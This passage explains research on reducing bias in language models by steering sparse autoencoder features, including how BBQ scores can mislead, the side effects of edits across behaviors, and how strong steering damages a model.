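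The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias gave the researchers 319 combinations to examine, and ten answers per question left some noise. A few combinations would probably show sizeable changes by chance, so replication would make the individual examples more convincing.

The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) has one example that resembles a test of output bias. Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering the gender bias awareness feature. Without steering, the model gave six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added that many nurses are men. At 12, it ignored the nurse and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching. These are single responses, but they suggest that turning up a feature about gender bias can make a model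 discuss the subject without making its pronouns more balanced.

### The neutrality feature

Turning up either of two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", reduced bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The largest reductions were for age, disability and physical appearance. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the bias score by 17% for age and 7% for disability, but by only about 3% overall.

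The multiple perspectives feature left accuracy on BBQ unchanged, but the neutrality feature lowered it slightly. One possible reason is that the neutrality feature made the model answer "unknown" more often. BBQ has ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, and clear ones, where the text says which person is the right answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the score for ambiguous questions combines two things:

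bias score = (share of questions where the model names someone) × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

Suppose a model names someone in 40% of ambiguous questions, and 75% of those answers match the stereotype. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it then names someone in only 10% of questions, the score falls to 0.05, even though 75% of those answers still match the stereotype.

Answering "unknown" more often helps on ambiguous questions but is an error on clear ones. When Li and colleagues applied an ordinary steering vector to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the bias score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The score for clear questions, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in only eight. On clear questions about religion, 83% of answers switched to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 48% to 8%.

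This doesn't happen in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering changed which group the model preferred on clear questions but had little effect on how often it answered "unknown". Changes in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the total change in only 17% of 99 combinations of model and settings. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude answered "unknown", so we can't tell how much of the neutrality feature's effect came from changes in that rate.

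### Why a label doesn't predict an effect

Anthropic labeled its features automatically, from the text that activated them. A label can be wrong, or it can give the right topic without showing whether the feature increases or decreases bias. Two of the 29 listed features have nearly the same description of neutrality, and two concern balanced views, but the post names only one from each pair as reducing bias in all nine categories.

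Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. The effect of turning the feature up depends on how later layers use the added vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes between input features, which detect patterns in the text, and output features, which make particular words more likely. In Gemma 2, a feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Turning it up slightly did little, but at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a feature in a later layer made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, although the text that activated the feature had no obvious connection to hair.

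Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing a model on ordinary text can't always reveal what an edit will do. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and y is zero for all ordinary text. If one model outputs x and another outputs x + 5y, they behave identically on that text. But an edit that raises y by 1 has no effect on the first model's output and raises the second's by 5.

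Developers with access to the model's weights can avoid this problem by calculating how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature's direction. Guo and colleagues tested this by switching off features in four pairings of a language model and a sparse autoencoder. The sensitivity calculation correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the features varied with the output on ordinary text were right in only 17% to 35% of cases. That is worse than guessing, perhaps because those predictions used only the last token and missed features that were active earlier in the text.

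Arad and colleagues propose a simpler check. They turn a feature up on a neutral prompt and measure whether the words associated with it become more likely. On a steering benchmark, excluding features that did badly on this check raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that dropping the check made little difference in its tests, so the check's value may depend on how researchers first choose the features.

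Checking that a feature makes the expected words more likely isn't enough to show that it reduces bias. The gender bias awareness feature might do that simply by making the model talk about gender. A developer could instead turn the feature up and down slightly, run neutral prompts such as the one about the nurse many times, and count the pronouns.

### A fairness feature that worked in both directions

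Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, also chose features by their descriptions, but in a vision-language model. They steered two versions of PaliGemma 2 with 12 features whose descriptions mentioned fairness, gender equity or similar ideas. Each model had to choose the caption with the right pronoun for a person at work in a picture. In a harder version of the test, the question also described the people's genders incorrectly.

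The researchers measured bias as accuracy for women minus accuracy for men, averaged over occupations. The table shows the results for the lower-resolution version of PaliGemma 2.

| People in the picture | Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary | 58% | 69% | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Two | Ordinary | 62% | 65% | −0.14 | −0.01 |
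| One | Misleading | 52% | 68% | −0.85 | +0.36 |
| Two | Misleading | 50% | 55% | −0.90 | +0.53 |

Accuracy improved in every test, but the bias reversed on misleading questions. If each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the last row would mean that the original model was right for about 95% of men and 5% of women, while the steered model was right for about 29% of men and 82% of women.

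These are also the best results from many combinations of feature, steering method and strength. Sasse and colleagues chose the best combination for each test using the same pictures on which they report the results, so the gains would probably be smaller on new pictures.

The best settings in the table all used the same feature, turned down for ordinary questions and up for misleading ones. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question a user will ask couldn't choose which way to turn it. On some of these tests, the original model almost always answered with the male pronoun, so perhaps any large disturbance would have made its answers more varied. Steering with a random vector of the same size would test this.

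### When concepts share features

Steering a correctly labeled feature can still have side effects if the model uses the same internal directions for several concepts. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* found this overlap between behaviors such as refusing requests and flattering users in models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Changing one behavior could also affect a second more than changing the second affected the first.

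Some of these links come from what the model has learned about people's opinions. Durmus and colleagues prompted Claude to hold various views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. Claude gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when the prompts generally supported abortion rights and 51% of the time when they generally opposed abortion. Steering the pro-life feature had a similar side effect, so at least part of the link doesn't depend on the method of steering. Comparing an edit with an equivalent prompt could help developers tell which side effects come only from the edit.

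Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects more broadly, using 17 datasets. They tested five methods based on steering vectors, not sparse autoencoder features, on three open language models. Their measure, entanglement, covers all the behaviors that an edit was not meant to change:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from canceling out, as opposite errors can in the stereotype gap.

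Edits meant to reduce bias also changed how often two of the models made up or contradicted facts. In one setup, making Qwen-2.5-7B less biased on BBQ could make it worse at rejecting openly prejudiced statements. Across all the edits, reasoning scores changed little (entanglement below 2%). Moral and political judgments changed the most, along with social behaviors such as flattery. A developer who tested only general knowledge and reasoning, as was done for Claude's sweet spot, could therefore miss most of the side effects.

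An overall bias score can also hide what an edit changed. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The researchers hypothesize that fine-tuning makes the model's internal vectors point in more similar directions, which would make it harder to change one behavior alone.

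Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 that go against the stereotype and 20 that are unrelated to it. Steering then turns 15 of the unrelated answers into ones that go against the stereotype. If we ignore unrelated answers, the stereotyped share falls from 63% to 53%, but the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers. Developers should therefore report each kind of answer separately. Raedler and colleagues use the term "intervention fidelity" for how closely an edit's actual effects match the intended ones.

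Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use a related term, specificity, for whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. They divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that behaviors closely related to the target stay as they should be. After an edit to balance pronouns, for example, the model should still use "she" for a nurse whom the text describes as a woman.
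- Robust specificity means that those related behaviors also survive unusual or adversarial inputs.

The exams in the Claude experiment tested the first kind, and the questions about other biases tested part of the second. The misleading questions in debiaSAE come closer to testing the third.

Broad testing takes a lot of work when there are thousands of candidate features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which ones would disturb other features, using information available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction was to others. Among 300 features in each of four models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disturbance ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to cause little disturbance affected about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect,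 than those predicted to cause a lot. The most useful predictors differed between models, so this method could shorten a list of candidates but wouldn't replace testing the ones that remain.

### Too much strength

Steering a model strongly enough can damage it, whatever the feature represents. This is the most likely explanation for the sharp drop in Claude's exam scores outside the sweet spot, because the scores dropped with all 29 features.

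The safe range differs between models, and an exam may not show where it ends. In Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy hardly changed up to a steering strength of 2, but the model had already become worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had risen by 30%. At a strength of 8, perplexity was about five times its original level and MMLU accuracy had fallen from 55% to 32%. The same strength barely affected Mistral-7B. (These numbers aren't on the same scale as Claude's steering factors.)

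*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, even within one model, features with many close neighbors took effect at much lower strengths than isolated ones. Using the same strength for every feature may therefore steer some too strongly and others too weakly. In debiaSAE, the best settings were all at −40 or 40, the limits of the tested range, so the tests don't show where the useful range ends.

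A developer can find the safe range by raising the steering strength in small steps and measuring perplexity and exam scores. They can also measure KL divergence, as in the DSO study, but on everyday requests. Siu and colleagues used KL divergence to reject edits that changed the model too much. Without this check, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

They also tried steering only when a prompt seemed to need it, which reduced side effects for some other behaviors but worked poorly for bias. They think this happened because the bias questions looked too much like the everyday requests used to decide when to steer, so the edit switched on too often.
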